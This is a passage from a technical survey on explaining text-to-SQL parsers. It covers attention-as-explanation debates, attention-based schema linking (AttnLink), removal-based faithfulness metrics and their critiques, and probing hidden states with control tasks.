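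The agreement was weak. On movie reviews, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between attention weights and gradients averaged 0.37, so the two measures put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50%. The correlation between attention weights and leave-one-out scores was about 0.30. The correlation with gradients was much higher, about 0.65, when a simple network that processed each word separately replaced the recurrent one.

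For the other condition, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, and often found them. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. Randomly shuffling the weights also often made little difference to the prediction.

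The recurrent network probably explains much of this, as Jain and Wallace suggested. It mixes information between words before the attention layer weights them, so many positions can hold the same evidence. If every position alone would give a score between 2.0 and 2.1, any set of weights will give a score in that range. Changing the weights did change the prediction in some cases where a few words were decisive, such as when the network predicted from a hospital record that a patient had diabetes.

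Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set individual attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest. In networks that typically attended to ten or fewer sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight left the decision unchanged for at least 85% of documents. They then removed items one at a time, in order of either gradient or attention weight, until the decision changed. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the weight order did. In models without an encoder to mix the words, attention weights did about as well as gradients or better.

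In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that the substitute weights did not come from any real model. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text, whereas a network learns its attention together with its other parts. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

They added a simple check, which was to give every word the same weight and see whether the network got worse. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that the network finds):

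F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records. Attention contributed little to the network's performance on the news task, so changing the weights there is weak evidence about attention in general.

They also trained networks to make the same predictions with different weights, but these weights could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's without affecting the predictions. They then passed the weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, this network reached an F1 of 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the substitute weights and 0.404 with equal weights, so the original weights contained information about which words mattered. But on another medical dataset, the substitute weights worked just as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter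 concluded that attention can provide plausible explanations, but that researchers should be cautious about treating it as the only faithful one.

The three studies agree more than their titles suggest. Attention weights contain some information about importance, but they are less reliable when the model has already combined information from different input words. A parser such as T5-large does this in every layer, so a high weight on the position of `year` in a late layer does not necessarily mean that the parser is using the word "year". None of the studies tested a model that generates text, and Jain and Wallace left such tasks for later work.

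### Newer evidence from language models

Research on language models has not shown that raw attention weights are reliable evidence of what a model uses. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) cites earlier findings that attention worked well for some models and very badly for others when used to trace a model's statements back to passages in its prompt. Its method learns how much each attention head should count.

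*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) shows that an attention head can attend to text the model doesn't use. It identified a head whose weights point to the answer in a supplied text. The weights still pointed there when the model ignored the text and answered from memory. In a parser, a head's weights could similarly point to `horsepower` while the parser writes `hp`.

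Gradients can correct for some of this. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes a method that multiplies each weight by its gradient and ignores negative gradients. A weight then counts only if increasing it would make the output more likely. Serrano and Smith had already found that a similar product was often a better guide than the weights alone.

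Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether moving attention changes what a model does. They increased the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head of four language models with up to 3 billion parameters, which raised the average weight on those tokens by 16% to 24%. They expected this to help the models use earlier text, but it had no effect on two models, possibly harmed a third, and produced gains and losses that canceled out in the fourth. However, they confirmed the higher weights only for tokens five positions away, while the tests of behavior covered distances of 40 to 90. The tokens they chose also have little in common with column names.

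*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recommends using attention to form hypotheses and then testing them with methods such as disabling heads. The evidence from language models supports that advice.

### Relevant columns in a T5 parser

Shao and Nakashole examined the attention weights of their T5-large parser to see whether its encoder performs schema linking. For each column in Spider's development set, they recorded how much it attended to the question, itself, the rest of the schema and the ten prefix-tuning entries. They then compared relevant columns, which belong in the correct query, with all others.

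The table gives average weights for four heads in layer 23, the last encoder layer (counting from 0). Each head has one row for relevant columns and one for irrelevant ones. The eight prefix entries not shown account for most of the remaining weight.

| Head | Columns | To the question | To own tokens | To rest of schema | To other input tokens | To prefix entry 0 | To prefix entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
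| 7 | Relevant | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| 7 | Irrelevant | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 8 | Relevant | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 8 | Irrelevant | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | Relevant | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 10 | Irrelevant | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| 11 | Relevant | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
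| 11 | Irrelevant | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.42 |

Head 8 shows the most intuitive pattern. A relevant column places 0.73 of its attention on the question, while an irrelevant one places 0.06 there and attends mainly to the rest of the schema. For the car question, one would expect `horsepower` and `year` to attend to the question in this head and `cylinders` to attend to other columns.

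Some heads in the encoder's lower layers also separate relevant columns from irrelevant ones. In layer 1, head 13's attention to the question is 0.42 from relevant columns and 0.04 from irrelevant ones. A column's vector has had little chance to take in context by then, so this head may mostly detect matching words. Shao and Nakashole found more heads with distinctive patterns in the higher layers.

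To measure how much the weights reveal, they trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs, to predict from them whether a column was relevant. Its inputs were the weights that differed clearly between the two groups. They compared it with exact name matching and with the columns that appeared in the parser's own SQL:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
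| Exact name match | 0.862 | 0.463 | 0.603 |
| Regression on attention weights | 0.867 | 0.854 | 0.860 |
| Columns in the parser's SQL | 0.932 | 0.899 | 0.915 |

The regression was about as precise as name matching but found 85% of the relevant columns instead of 46%, so the weights must contain information beyond exact string matches. Accuracy would have been a poor measure because fewer than 10% of columns are relevant, and a classifier that rejected every column would be right more than 90% of the time.

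Shao and Nakashole concluded that the encoder has learned schema linking. The result supports this in the sense that the encoder's attention depends on whether a column is relevant. But the regression was trained on the correct queries, so it predicts which columns the parser *should* use. To explain the parser's behavior, it would also have to predict the parser's mistakes. A direct test would check whether, when the parser chose a wrong column, the attention weights were higher for that column or for the right one.

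The study also simplified the task by using only the first token of each column name and leaving out columns whose names appear more than once in the schema. The car database, for example, has an `id` column in both `car_makers` and `cars_data`. Choosing between such columns is one of the harder parts of schema linking.

### Attention to a position that holds no word

Heads 10 and 11 distinguish irrelevant columns from relevant ones in a way that a heat map over the input would not show. In head 10, 0.45 of an irrelevant column's attention goes to prefix entry 4, compared with 0.01 of a relevant column's. That entry is a set of learned numbers, the same for every question, that does not correspond to any word.

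If a heat map of head 10 left out the prefix and rescaled the remaining weights, it would show nearly the same emphasis on the question for relevant and irrelevant columns. The actual input receives 0.68 of the attention from relevant columns and only 0.17 from irrelevant ones. The question receives 0.05 and 0.01, so its share of the attention to the input is about 7% for relevant columns (0.05 / 0.68) and about 6% for irrelevant ones (0.01 / 0.17).

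Many language models have attention sinks, which are positions that receive a lot of attention despite having little meaning. The first token of the input is a common one. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, explain that a sink's effect also depends on the length of its value vector, which the head multiplies by the attention weight. A position with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2 contributes a vector of length 0.4, almost seven times as long. Binkowski and colleagues trained a classifier to detect false statements, and it relied mainly on sinks with large value vectors, though they did not claim that those sinks caused the falsehoods.

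If prefix entry 4 has a small value vector, head 10 has almost no effect on the irrelevant columns that attend to it. If the vector is large, the head adds a signal to those columns that could mark them as irrelevant for the decoder. The attention weights are the same in both cases, so a researcher would have to measure the value vectors or change the weights to tell which is happening.

### AttnLink: ranking columns by attention

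Song and colleagues built AttnLink, a tool that uses attention for schema linking. It gives a language model the question, the full schema and a list of candidate columns in the form `horsepower@cars_data`. The prompt instructs the model to copy exactly one relevant name from the list, choosing at random if several are relevant. AttnLink then reads the attention at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to produce the first token of its answer, so the model does not have to generate any text.

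A column's score sᵢ is the mean attention to its tokens in the candidate list. AttnLink converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

πᵢ = sᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ sⱼ^(1/τ)

AttnLink keeps the highest-ranked columns until their combined share of the total score reaches a chosen threshold, such as 90%. Suppose four columns have scores of 0.36, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01, ignoring the tiny constant that the full formula adds to each. With τ = 1, the top two have 91% of the total, so AttnLink keeps only those two. With τ = 2, it replaces each score with its square root, which reduces the top two's share to 77%, so it keeps a third column. A higher τ lowers the risk of losing a necessary column but keeps more irrelevant ones.

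The untrained version uses a single head, which Song and colleagues chose by testing the available heads on 400 questions from BIRD's training set. In Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about 9 billion parameters, the best was head 9 in layer 23. The same head came first in separate evaluations on BIRD, Spider and Spider2-SQLite, a set of 135 questions about complex business databases. It also ranked first when they reordered the candidates in eight random ways, so the choice is unlikely to be luck. The method does not change the model, but it still needs some labelled questions.

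This search could cover only eight layers of Qwen3.5-9B. The others use linear attention, which takes less compute but has no equivalent query and key vectors. In such models, attention weights show only part of how information moves between tokens.

The main measure was mean average precision, or mAP. For one question, average precision takes the precision at the rank of each relevant column and averages the results. If the two relevant columns are ranked first and third, it is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. The mAP is the mean over all questions, given here in percent. The comparison included rerankers, which are language models that score each column against the question separately:

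| Method | Model | Spider | BIRD | Spider2-SQLite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 89.68 | 71.75 | 63.11 |
| Attention, untrained | Llama3.1-8B | 87.05 | 73.15 | 55.11 |
| Attention, untrained | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 88.36 | 75.82 | 59.09 |
| Attention, untrained | Qwen3.5-9B | 92.27 | 79.84 | 67.80 |
| Attention, trained | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 98.96 | 95.25 | 81.25 |
| Attention, trained | Qwen3.5-9B | 99.22 | 95.95 | 83.29 |

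A single head of Qwen3.5-9B, without training, ranked columns better than the reranker on all three datasets. AttnLink was also faster, since it needed one pass per question, while the reranker needed about 76 on BIRD. The heads chosen in Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B beat the reranker on BIRD but not on the other two datasets.

A good ranking does not identify exactly which columns a query needs. At the default settings, the untrained version with Qwen3.5-9B kept 98% of the necessary columns on BIRD, but only 23% of the columns it kept were necessary. Song and colleagues chose those settings because a parser can ignore an extra column but cannot easily recover a missing one. This low precision would be a more serious problem in an explanation.

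Engineers can already use the untrained version of AttnLink through an open-source add-on for vLLM, a program for running language models (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *vLLM Hook v1*). The add-on makes the method easier to use but provides no evidence about how parsers work.

### Copying a name compared with writing a query

The untrained results show that a head in an ordinary language model can locate relevant columns, but not that the model uses this head when it writes SQL, because AttnLink reads the attention when the model is about to copy a column name. If the prompt asked for SQL, the next token would usually be `SELECT` or the start of some reasoning rather than a column name.

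One of Song and colleagues' experiments shows how much the prompt matters. They kept the question, the schema and the candidate list but asked Qwen3.5-9B to identify and briefly explain all the relevant columns. With the same head, mAP fell from 79.84 to 25.61 on BIRD and from 92.27 to 34.72 on Spider. In one Spider example, relevant columns received about 60 times as much attention as irrelevant ones under the copying prompt, but less than a fifth as much under the new prompt.

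This head seems to retrieve the name that the model is about to copy. It does not seem to be a general detector of relevance, because the model still had to find relevant columns to explain them. Song and colleagues did not search for a new head under the second prompt, so another head may have found the relevant columns there.

Training changes what the weights mean. The trained version adjusts the model so that the attention of one head matches the correct columns. The main part of its training loss is

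L = −log Σ_{i ∈ G} πᵢ

where G is the set of correct columns. The loss is 0 when all the attention to the candidates goes to correct columns. A second part penalizes the model if any correct column gets too small a share, since otherwise one easy column could take nearly everything.

The attention then agrees with the labels because it was trained to. Almost any head would work, since heads from layers 15 to 31 all reached an mAP of about 95 or 96 on BIRD after training, though two heads in layer 3 reached only about 76. The high scores show that the model has the information needed to find the columns by the middle layers and that training can direct it into a chosen head, but not where that information was before training.

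The result also does not depend much on attention. JOLT-SQL, which trains a classifier on hidden states, reached 94.90 on BIRD with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, close to AttnLink's 95.25 with the same model.

Song and colleagues also passed the selected columns to separate parsers. With Qwen3.5-9B as the parser, execution accuracy on BIRD was 69.1% with the trained version, 67.2% with the untrained version and 64.6% with the reranker. The selection helps by changing which columns the parser receives, but these results do not show how the parser chooses among them.

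Song and colleagues describe the attention as "an operational rather than causal signal". To test whether it affects the SQL, a researcher could read the same head just after the parser has written `SELECT avg(`, reduce its weight on `horsepower`, and see whether the parser still writes that column name.

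## Testing attributions against the parser's behaviour and against human judgement

An attribution method returns scores for any parser and question, even when the scores have little to do with how the parser chose its output. To test faithfulness, researchers remove the highest-scoring inputs, or keep only those, and measure how the output changes. To test plausibility, they ask whether a person would have chosen the same inputs.

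### Sufficiency and necessity

Both of the usual faithfulness measures for generated text rely on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a given text. For an output y of m tokens, it is

PPL(y | x) = exp( −(1/m) · Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 12 means it was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing each token from 12 equally likely options. If each of the eleven tokens in the car query has a probability of 0.95, the query's perplexity is 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

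Tuan and colleagues defined sufficiency as the perplexity of the output when the model receives only the top-scoring K% of the inputs, x_A. Necessity is the change in perplexity when the model receives everything else, x_R:

Sufficiency = PPL(y | x_A)

Necessity = PPL(y | x_R) / PPL(y | x)

A good explanation has low sufficiency and high necessity. Studies of classifiers use similar measures based on probabilities, and call the removal measure comprehensiveness.

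The horsepower example from the section on feature attribution has three inputs: the question word "horsepower" (Q), the column (C) and the word "average" (A). Suppose an explanation may pick only one of them as the most important, and the output is the single token `horsepower`:

| Input picked | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency | Probability without it | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
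| Q | 0.30 | 3.3 | 0.24 | 4.0 |
| C | 0.20 | 5.0 | 0.30 | 3.2 |
| A | 0.02 | 50 | 0.95 | 1.02 |

Q wins on both measures, and picking A gives terrible scores.

Averaging over a whole query can hide a large drop in the probability of one token. If removing some inputs lowers the probability of `horsepower` to 0.02 but leaves the other ten tokens at 0.95, perplexity rises only from 1.05 to 1.50, although the parser would almost certainly write a different query.

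The choice of K also matters. The car question has 40 inputs, so the top 10% is four, but the query depends on at least six: "average", "before", "1980", `horsepower`, `year` and `cars_data`. Even a perfect explanation would probably have poor sufficiency at that setting.

### Six methods on one parser

Rai and colleagues used these measures to compare explanations of a text-to-SQL parser, the T5-base version of UnifiedSKG, which has about 220 million parameters and was trained on Spider with prefix-tuning. They chose it over the 3-billion-parameter version because most of the methods run the parser on many altered inputs, which would have taken too much computation with the larger model.

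The comparison covered LIME, Shapley values, Kernel SHAP, LERG_L, LERG_S and attention, taken as the last layer's cross-attention weights averaged over its heads. LERG_S did best on both sufficiency and necessity, and Kernel SHAP came close. Methods based on Shapley values generally beat the others, and attention beat LIME and LERG_L. The results appear only as curves over K, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

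Attention did surprisingly well for a method that needs only one run of the parser. It did badly in the dialogue study by Tuan and colleagues, where people shown only the words with the most attention picked the right reply 34.8% of the time, slightly less often than people shown random words. That test measured how useful the words were to people, so the two results don't conflict. A parser also copies many of its output tokens from the input, which may make its cross-attention more informative than a dialogue model's.

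Tuan and colleagues suspected that the regressions behind LIME and LERG_L had not reached their best fit in the dialogue study. The same problem could have weakened both methods here, since a schema adds dozens of inputs. If so, a larger sample might change the ranking.

The ranking may also not hold for other models. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) compared similar methods on a movie review classifier, and LIME beat Shapley values on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

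### Whether the explanations look right

Rai and colleagues then read LERG_S explanations and judged whether they matched human intuition. They labelled each one plausible or partially plausible, and found none that was completely implausible. The intervals below are exact 95% confidence intervals, assuming 20 examples in every sample:

| Sample | Plausible | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct queries | 85% | 62% to 97% |
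| Wrong queries | 70% | 46% to 88% |
| Extra-hard queries | 80% | 56% to 94% |
| Each of the three easier levels | over 90% | 75% to 100% (for 19 of 20) |
| Databases seen in training | 75% | 51% to 91% |
| New databases | 80% | 56% to 94% |

Of the explanations of correct queries that were checked, 80% tied each fragment of the query to the appropriate part of the input.

Samples of 20 are too small for most of these comparisons. Explanations were plausible for 17 of 20 correct queries and 14 of 20 wrong ones. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would occur about 45% of the time. The data are compatible with a true difference of about −11 to +39 percentage points, and reliably detecting a difference of 15 points would take about 120 examples per group. The counts for new and familiar databases differ by only one example.

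Difficulty is the factor most likely to have a real effect. At least 57 of 60 explanations were plausible at the three easier levels, compared with 16 of 20 for extra-hard queries. Chance would produce a gap of that size about 6% of the time. However, the figures for difficulty are hard to reconcile with the first comparison. Each level presumably includes both correct and wrong queries, so its rate should fall between 70% and 85%, but three of the four levels exceed 90%. Either the samples were unrepresentative or the standard for "plausible" changed between them.

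Even if the rates are accurate, a plausible explanation is poor evidence that a query is right. Suppose a parser is right 70% of the time, and its explanations are plausible for 85% of right queries and 70% of wrong ones. A plausible explanation then raises the chance that the query is right only to 74%, while a partially plausible one lowers it to 54%.

This is expected, given the kinds of mistakes parsers make. When the parser wrote `hp` instead of `horsepower`, it may well have been responding to the right word in the question. If so, highlighting that word is both faithful and plausible, even though the query is wrong. Users therefore need other information to decide whether to trust a query. *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024), a user study of text-to-SQL, included the parser's confidence score in all three kinds of explanation it compared.

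Asking people which explanation they prefer has similar limits. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets users group words into phrases before Kernel SHAP scores them. Four people with machine learning experience chose explanations with human-made groups as the most helpful in 64% of comparisons, against 28% and 8% for two automatic methods. To counter confirmation bias, the tool also plots how the model's output changes as it removes or inserts the top-scoring phrases.

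### Objections to testing by removal

One objection is that these tests, like removal-based attribution, rely on unnatural inputs. Keeping only the top 20% of a parser's inputs leaves a few question words and scattered column names, and performance may drop partly because that string is strange. Hase and colleagues reply that, for one particular trained model, there is no doubt that the researcher's change to the inputs caused the drop. But they accept that chance affects these tests in the same way it affects attribution scores.

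Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how badly such scores can fail to measure what they are meant to. They added a detector to a movie-review classifier to recognize whether an input was a complete review, only the highlighted words, or a review without those words. The system returned the original prediction for complete reviews and whatever probability would give the best score for the other two.

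Adding the detector raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and highlights for complete reviews generally stayed the same. Randomly chosen highlights scored 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME, the best method without the detector. Ordinary parsers contain no such detector, but the experiment shows that the score can change greatly while what a user sees stays largely the same.

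Another objection is that removal tests favor methods that themselves work by removal. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argue that such a test is itself an attribution method, so it measures how similar two methods are. They compared three methods on a sentiment classifier. Leave-one-out deletes a word, Marg averages over likely replacements for it, and HEDGE replaces the words around it with padding. Higher scores are better:

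| What the test does | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes important words | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces important words with likely alternatives | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Replaces unimportant words with padding | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |

Each method won the test that most resembled its own procedure.

Zhou and Shah took this argument further. If a high score on these measures makes an explanation good, a program can search for the ranking of words that scores highest. Their search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740, against 0.682 for LIME and 0.612 for Shapley values. They also proved that leave-one-out gets the best possible result on two other measures, because those measures are defined by the effect of removing a single word.

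This affects how to interpret the results of Rai and colleagues. The logarithm of necessity is the average fall in the log-probability of the output tokens when inputs are removed. LERG_S scores an input by the average rise in log-probability when it is added, which is nearly the same quantity, so LERG_S had an advantage. Attention's lead over LIME and LERG_L is more informative than LERG_S's position in the ranking, because LIME and LERG_L also work by removing inputs and this bias therefore cannot explain why attention beat them.

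Zhou and Shah nevertheless defend the measures in part. They trained classifiers on reviews with random labels and added words that gave the label away, so a good explanation had to highlight those words. The explanations found by search identified single added words perfectly. When the giveaway was a sentence added to one of the two classes, these explanations identified 92% of its words, against 84% for LIME. When it was a change to common words, such as "a" to "the", they scored 60%, against 65% for Shapley values. Explanations that scored high on removal measures therefore identified the true cause in some cases but not all.

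Plain gradients had the lowest comprehensiveness of any real method in that study, at 0.327. But when the researchers added a giveaway sentence to reviews of both classes, gradients identified 70% of its words, close to LIME's 72%. Removal tests therefore probably underrate gradient methods. Rai and colleagues tested no gradient methods, so their ranking does not show how well gradients explain a parser.

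A researcher could run a similar experiment with a parser by training it on data in which an added word in the question always occurs with `DESC`, the keyword for descending order, in the query, and then checking which methods highlight that word.

### Proposed repairs

More recent work has mostly tried to improve removal tests instead of replacing them. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compares each explanation with 50 random sets of words of the same size. The explanation's win rate is the share of those sets it beats at preserving the model's prediction. The paper removes the remaining words in two ways, by deleting them and by replacing them with words from other examples.

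The tests covered seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. For attention in Llama 3.2, on a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate against random words was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. A researcher would have judged the same explanations faithful using only deletion, but worse than random using only replacement. For a Qwen model on the same task, the two rates were 77.3% and 77.5%, which is much stronger evidence of faithfulness. With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method did worse than random words, mostly those using gradient-based methods.

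These checks would be easy to add to the parser experiment. Besides deleting schema items, a researcher could replace them with columns from other Spider databases and see whether LERG_S still came first.

Other measures try to use the size of each score as well as its rank. *Noiser* (2025) points out that ordinary removal treats all the selected tokens as equally important. "Soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness keep or blank out each token at random, with a probability that depends on its score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in these soft versions. For example, one method might give four tokens scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, while another gives them 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04. Both rank the tokens in the same order, but the sufficiency test keeps 50% of the tokens on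 average for the first method and only 30% for the second, so the first may score better just because the model sees more of the input.

Their correction raises each method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of tokens on average. In this example, an α of 0.5 turns the second set of scores into the first. With the correction, no method was consistently best on sufficiency for the Llama and Mistral models they tested. Rai and colleagues didn't need this correction because they kept or removed the same percentage of inputs for every method.

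Another option is to train the model on incomplete inputs, as Hase and colleagues did. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) did this for the RoBERTa model without lowering its performance on any of 16 datasets. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes such training part of the definition of faithfulness. An explanation must correctly predict the effects of changes to the input, and the model must have been trained on changes of that kind.

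Researchers can also keep the model unchanged and make the altered inputs more natural. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) do this in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* by generating fluent alternatives to the original text. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) avoids removing words by using subject-verb agreement, a task where grammar determines which word matters. This assumes that the model follows the grammar, as a person would.

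None of these repairs makes scores comparable between parsers. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) showed that the highest and lowest scores any explanation can reach on a common removal measure depend on the model. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that models can also fill gaps from memory, which limits the effect of removing even the right sentences. Similarly, a parser might still write a common column such as `name` after the words that pointed to it are removed.

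### Links labelled by people

For schema linking, human judgement can be measured on samples much larger than 20. Spider-L adds labels to Spider that show which question words refer to which columns and tables. *Awakening Latent Grounding from Pretrained Language Models for Semantic Parsing* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses them to test links derived from word removal. Its method, Erasing-then-Awakening, is trained without these labels.

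The first step trains BERT, a language model that reads text but does not generate it, to predict the probability pₖ that each schema item k belongs in the query. The training data comes from the correct SQL queries.

The second step erases one question word at a time, by replacing it with a token for unknown words, and records the fall in each probability:

Δₙₖ = lₖ · max(0, pₖ − p̂ₙₖ)

Here p̂ₙₖ is the probability of item k without word n, and lₖ is 1 if the correct query contains the item and 0 otherwise. In one example, erasing "stadium" lowered the probability of `Venue` from 0.92 to 0.65, which gives a score of 0.27. The method is leave-one-out with negative scores set to zero.

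The third step trains a small added module to predict the links. It computes a match gₙₖ between the vectors of word n and item k, much as an attention head does, and converts the matches into shares that add up to 1 over the question words:

αₙₖ = exp(gₙₖ) / Σᵢ exp(gᵢₖ)

Training maximizes Σₙ Σₖ Δₙₖ · log αₙₖ, so words with large erasure scores should receive large shares. The method then keeps the pairs whose share exceeds a threshold.

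The table compares the predicted pairs of words and columns with the human labels, in percent. SQUALL is a similar dataset of questions about Wikipedia tables. The supervised systems, a different one for each dataset, trained on human-labelled links:

| Method | Spider-L precision | Spider-L recall | Spider-L F1 | SQUALL F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 61.4 | 69.1 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| Similarity of BERT's vectors, no training | 16.6 | 8.0 | 10.8 | 15.7 |
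| Erasing-then-Awakening | 86.1 | 79.3 | 82.5 | 69.0 |
| Supervised systems | 82.6 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 75.8 |

On Spider-L, the method matched a system trained on labelled links. On SQUALL it fell almost seven points short, but when Liu and colleagues examined a sample of its apparent errors there, they found that 21.0% were correct links that the human labels had missed.

The erasure scores from the second step aligned poorly with the labels when used directly. On SQUALL, Liu and colleagues found that the scores' F1 stayed well below that of the full method throughout training, with every rescaling they tried. The scores were generally small and differed little from word to word.

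The third step's success is therefore somewhat puzzling, because it learns only from those same scores. For a single question, the shares that maximize the training objective are the erasure scores divided by their sum. If erasing "produced", "before" and "1980" lowered the probability of `year` by 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the best shares would be 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Liu and colleagues tried that rescaling, and it did badly. The improvement probably comes from training one module on thousands of questions, which averages out much of the noise in individual scores. BERT's earlier training also matters, since the same procedure with an untrained network in its place reached an F1 of only about 40 on SQUALL.

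Leave-one-out scores for a single question can be too noisy to show which word goes with which column, even when the model has the information to link them. But disagreement with human labels does not prove that the scores were unfaithful, because BERT may have relied on words that a person would ignore. For example, Ju and colleagues trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a text, then replaced the questions with blanks. The model kept its original answer 64.0% of the time. A faithful explanation of those answers would give the question little weight and would score badly against human labels.

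Basu and Chakraborty tested whether the two standards are related, using the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In three language models, the correlation between an explanation's win rate and its overlap with the words people highlighted was between −0.04 and 0.04. With about 400 examples per model, they could not rule out a weak relationship, but a strong one is very unlikely.

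Liu and colleagues fed the links from Erasing-then-Awakening into a parser that used BERT, and the share of Spider queries whose clauses all matched the correct query rose from 57.4% to 64.5%. With a larger version of BERT, it rose from 61.0% to 70.8%. Zhou and Shah recommend judging explanations by practical benefits of this kind. But the modified parser received the links as an extra input, so its gains do not show that the original parser made the same links internally.

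## Probing: what the hidden states contain about the schema and the query

Attribution methods score inputs by their effect on the parser's output, while probing tests what information the hidden states contain, even if it doesn't affect the output. For the car question, a probe could test whether the vector for `year`, taken before the parser has written any SQL, can be used to predict that the query needs this column.

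### Building and scoring a probe

To build a probe for schema linking, a researcher runs the parser on many questions and saves the hidden state of every column at one layer. A name with several tokens has several vectors, which the researcher usually averages. Each column gets a label of 1 if the correct query contains it and 0 otherwise. A small classifier then learns to predict the label from the vector, while the parser's own weights stay fixed. The simplest choice is logistic regression:

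p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The test questions should concern databases absent from the training data. Repeating the procedure at each layer shows where the information becomes easy to extract.

The labels depend on what "relevant" means. In *Extractive Schema Linking for Text-to-SQL*, Glass, Eyceoz and colleagues (2025) derived theirs by parsing the correct query. They compared these with older labels produced partly by string matching and partly by people. The two sets differed for 4,816 of 7,000 Spider training questions, mostly because the query joined two tables on columns that the question did not mention. A probe for columns in the query therefore tests for different information than a probe for columns mentioned in the question.

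Because most columns are irrelevant, many studies report AUC (the area under the ROC curve) instead of accuracy. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen relevant column gets a higher score than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so guessing gives 0.5. If two relevant columns score 0.9 and 0.4 and three irrelevant ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the relevant column scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUC is 0.83.

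Glass and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.998 on Spider's development set with a linear layer on a language model's final hidden states, but they trained the language model along with the linear layer. *JOLT-SQL* (2025) also uses such a layer as one component of a trained system. Training the whole model can put the information where the linear layer can use it, as it did with the attention heads in AttnLink. Scores from such systems show what a model can learn to represent, which may be more than an ordinary parser represents.

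They repeated the list of columns after the question, because in a decoder-only model a column's vector contains nothing about text that comes later. This also matters for true probes, because a probe on columns listed before the question would find no link between them and the question, however well the parser worked.

### Controls

A high score may reflect the probe's own learning. Each vector in T5-large has 1,024 numbers, and a probe with enough parameters may learn to predict the answer from traces of the original words in them. One control is to train the same probe on vectors from a model with the same architecture but random weights. These vectors still depend on the input, but nothing in them comes from training the model.

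Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed another control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorizing them. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

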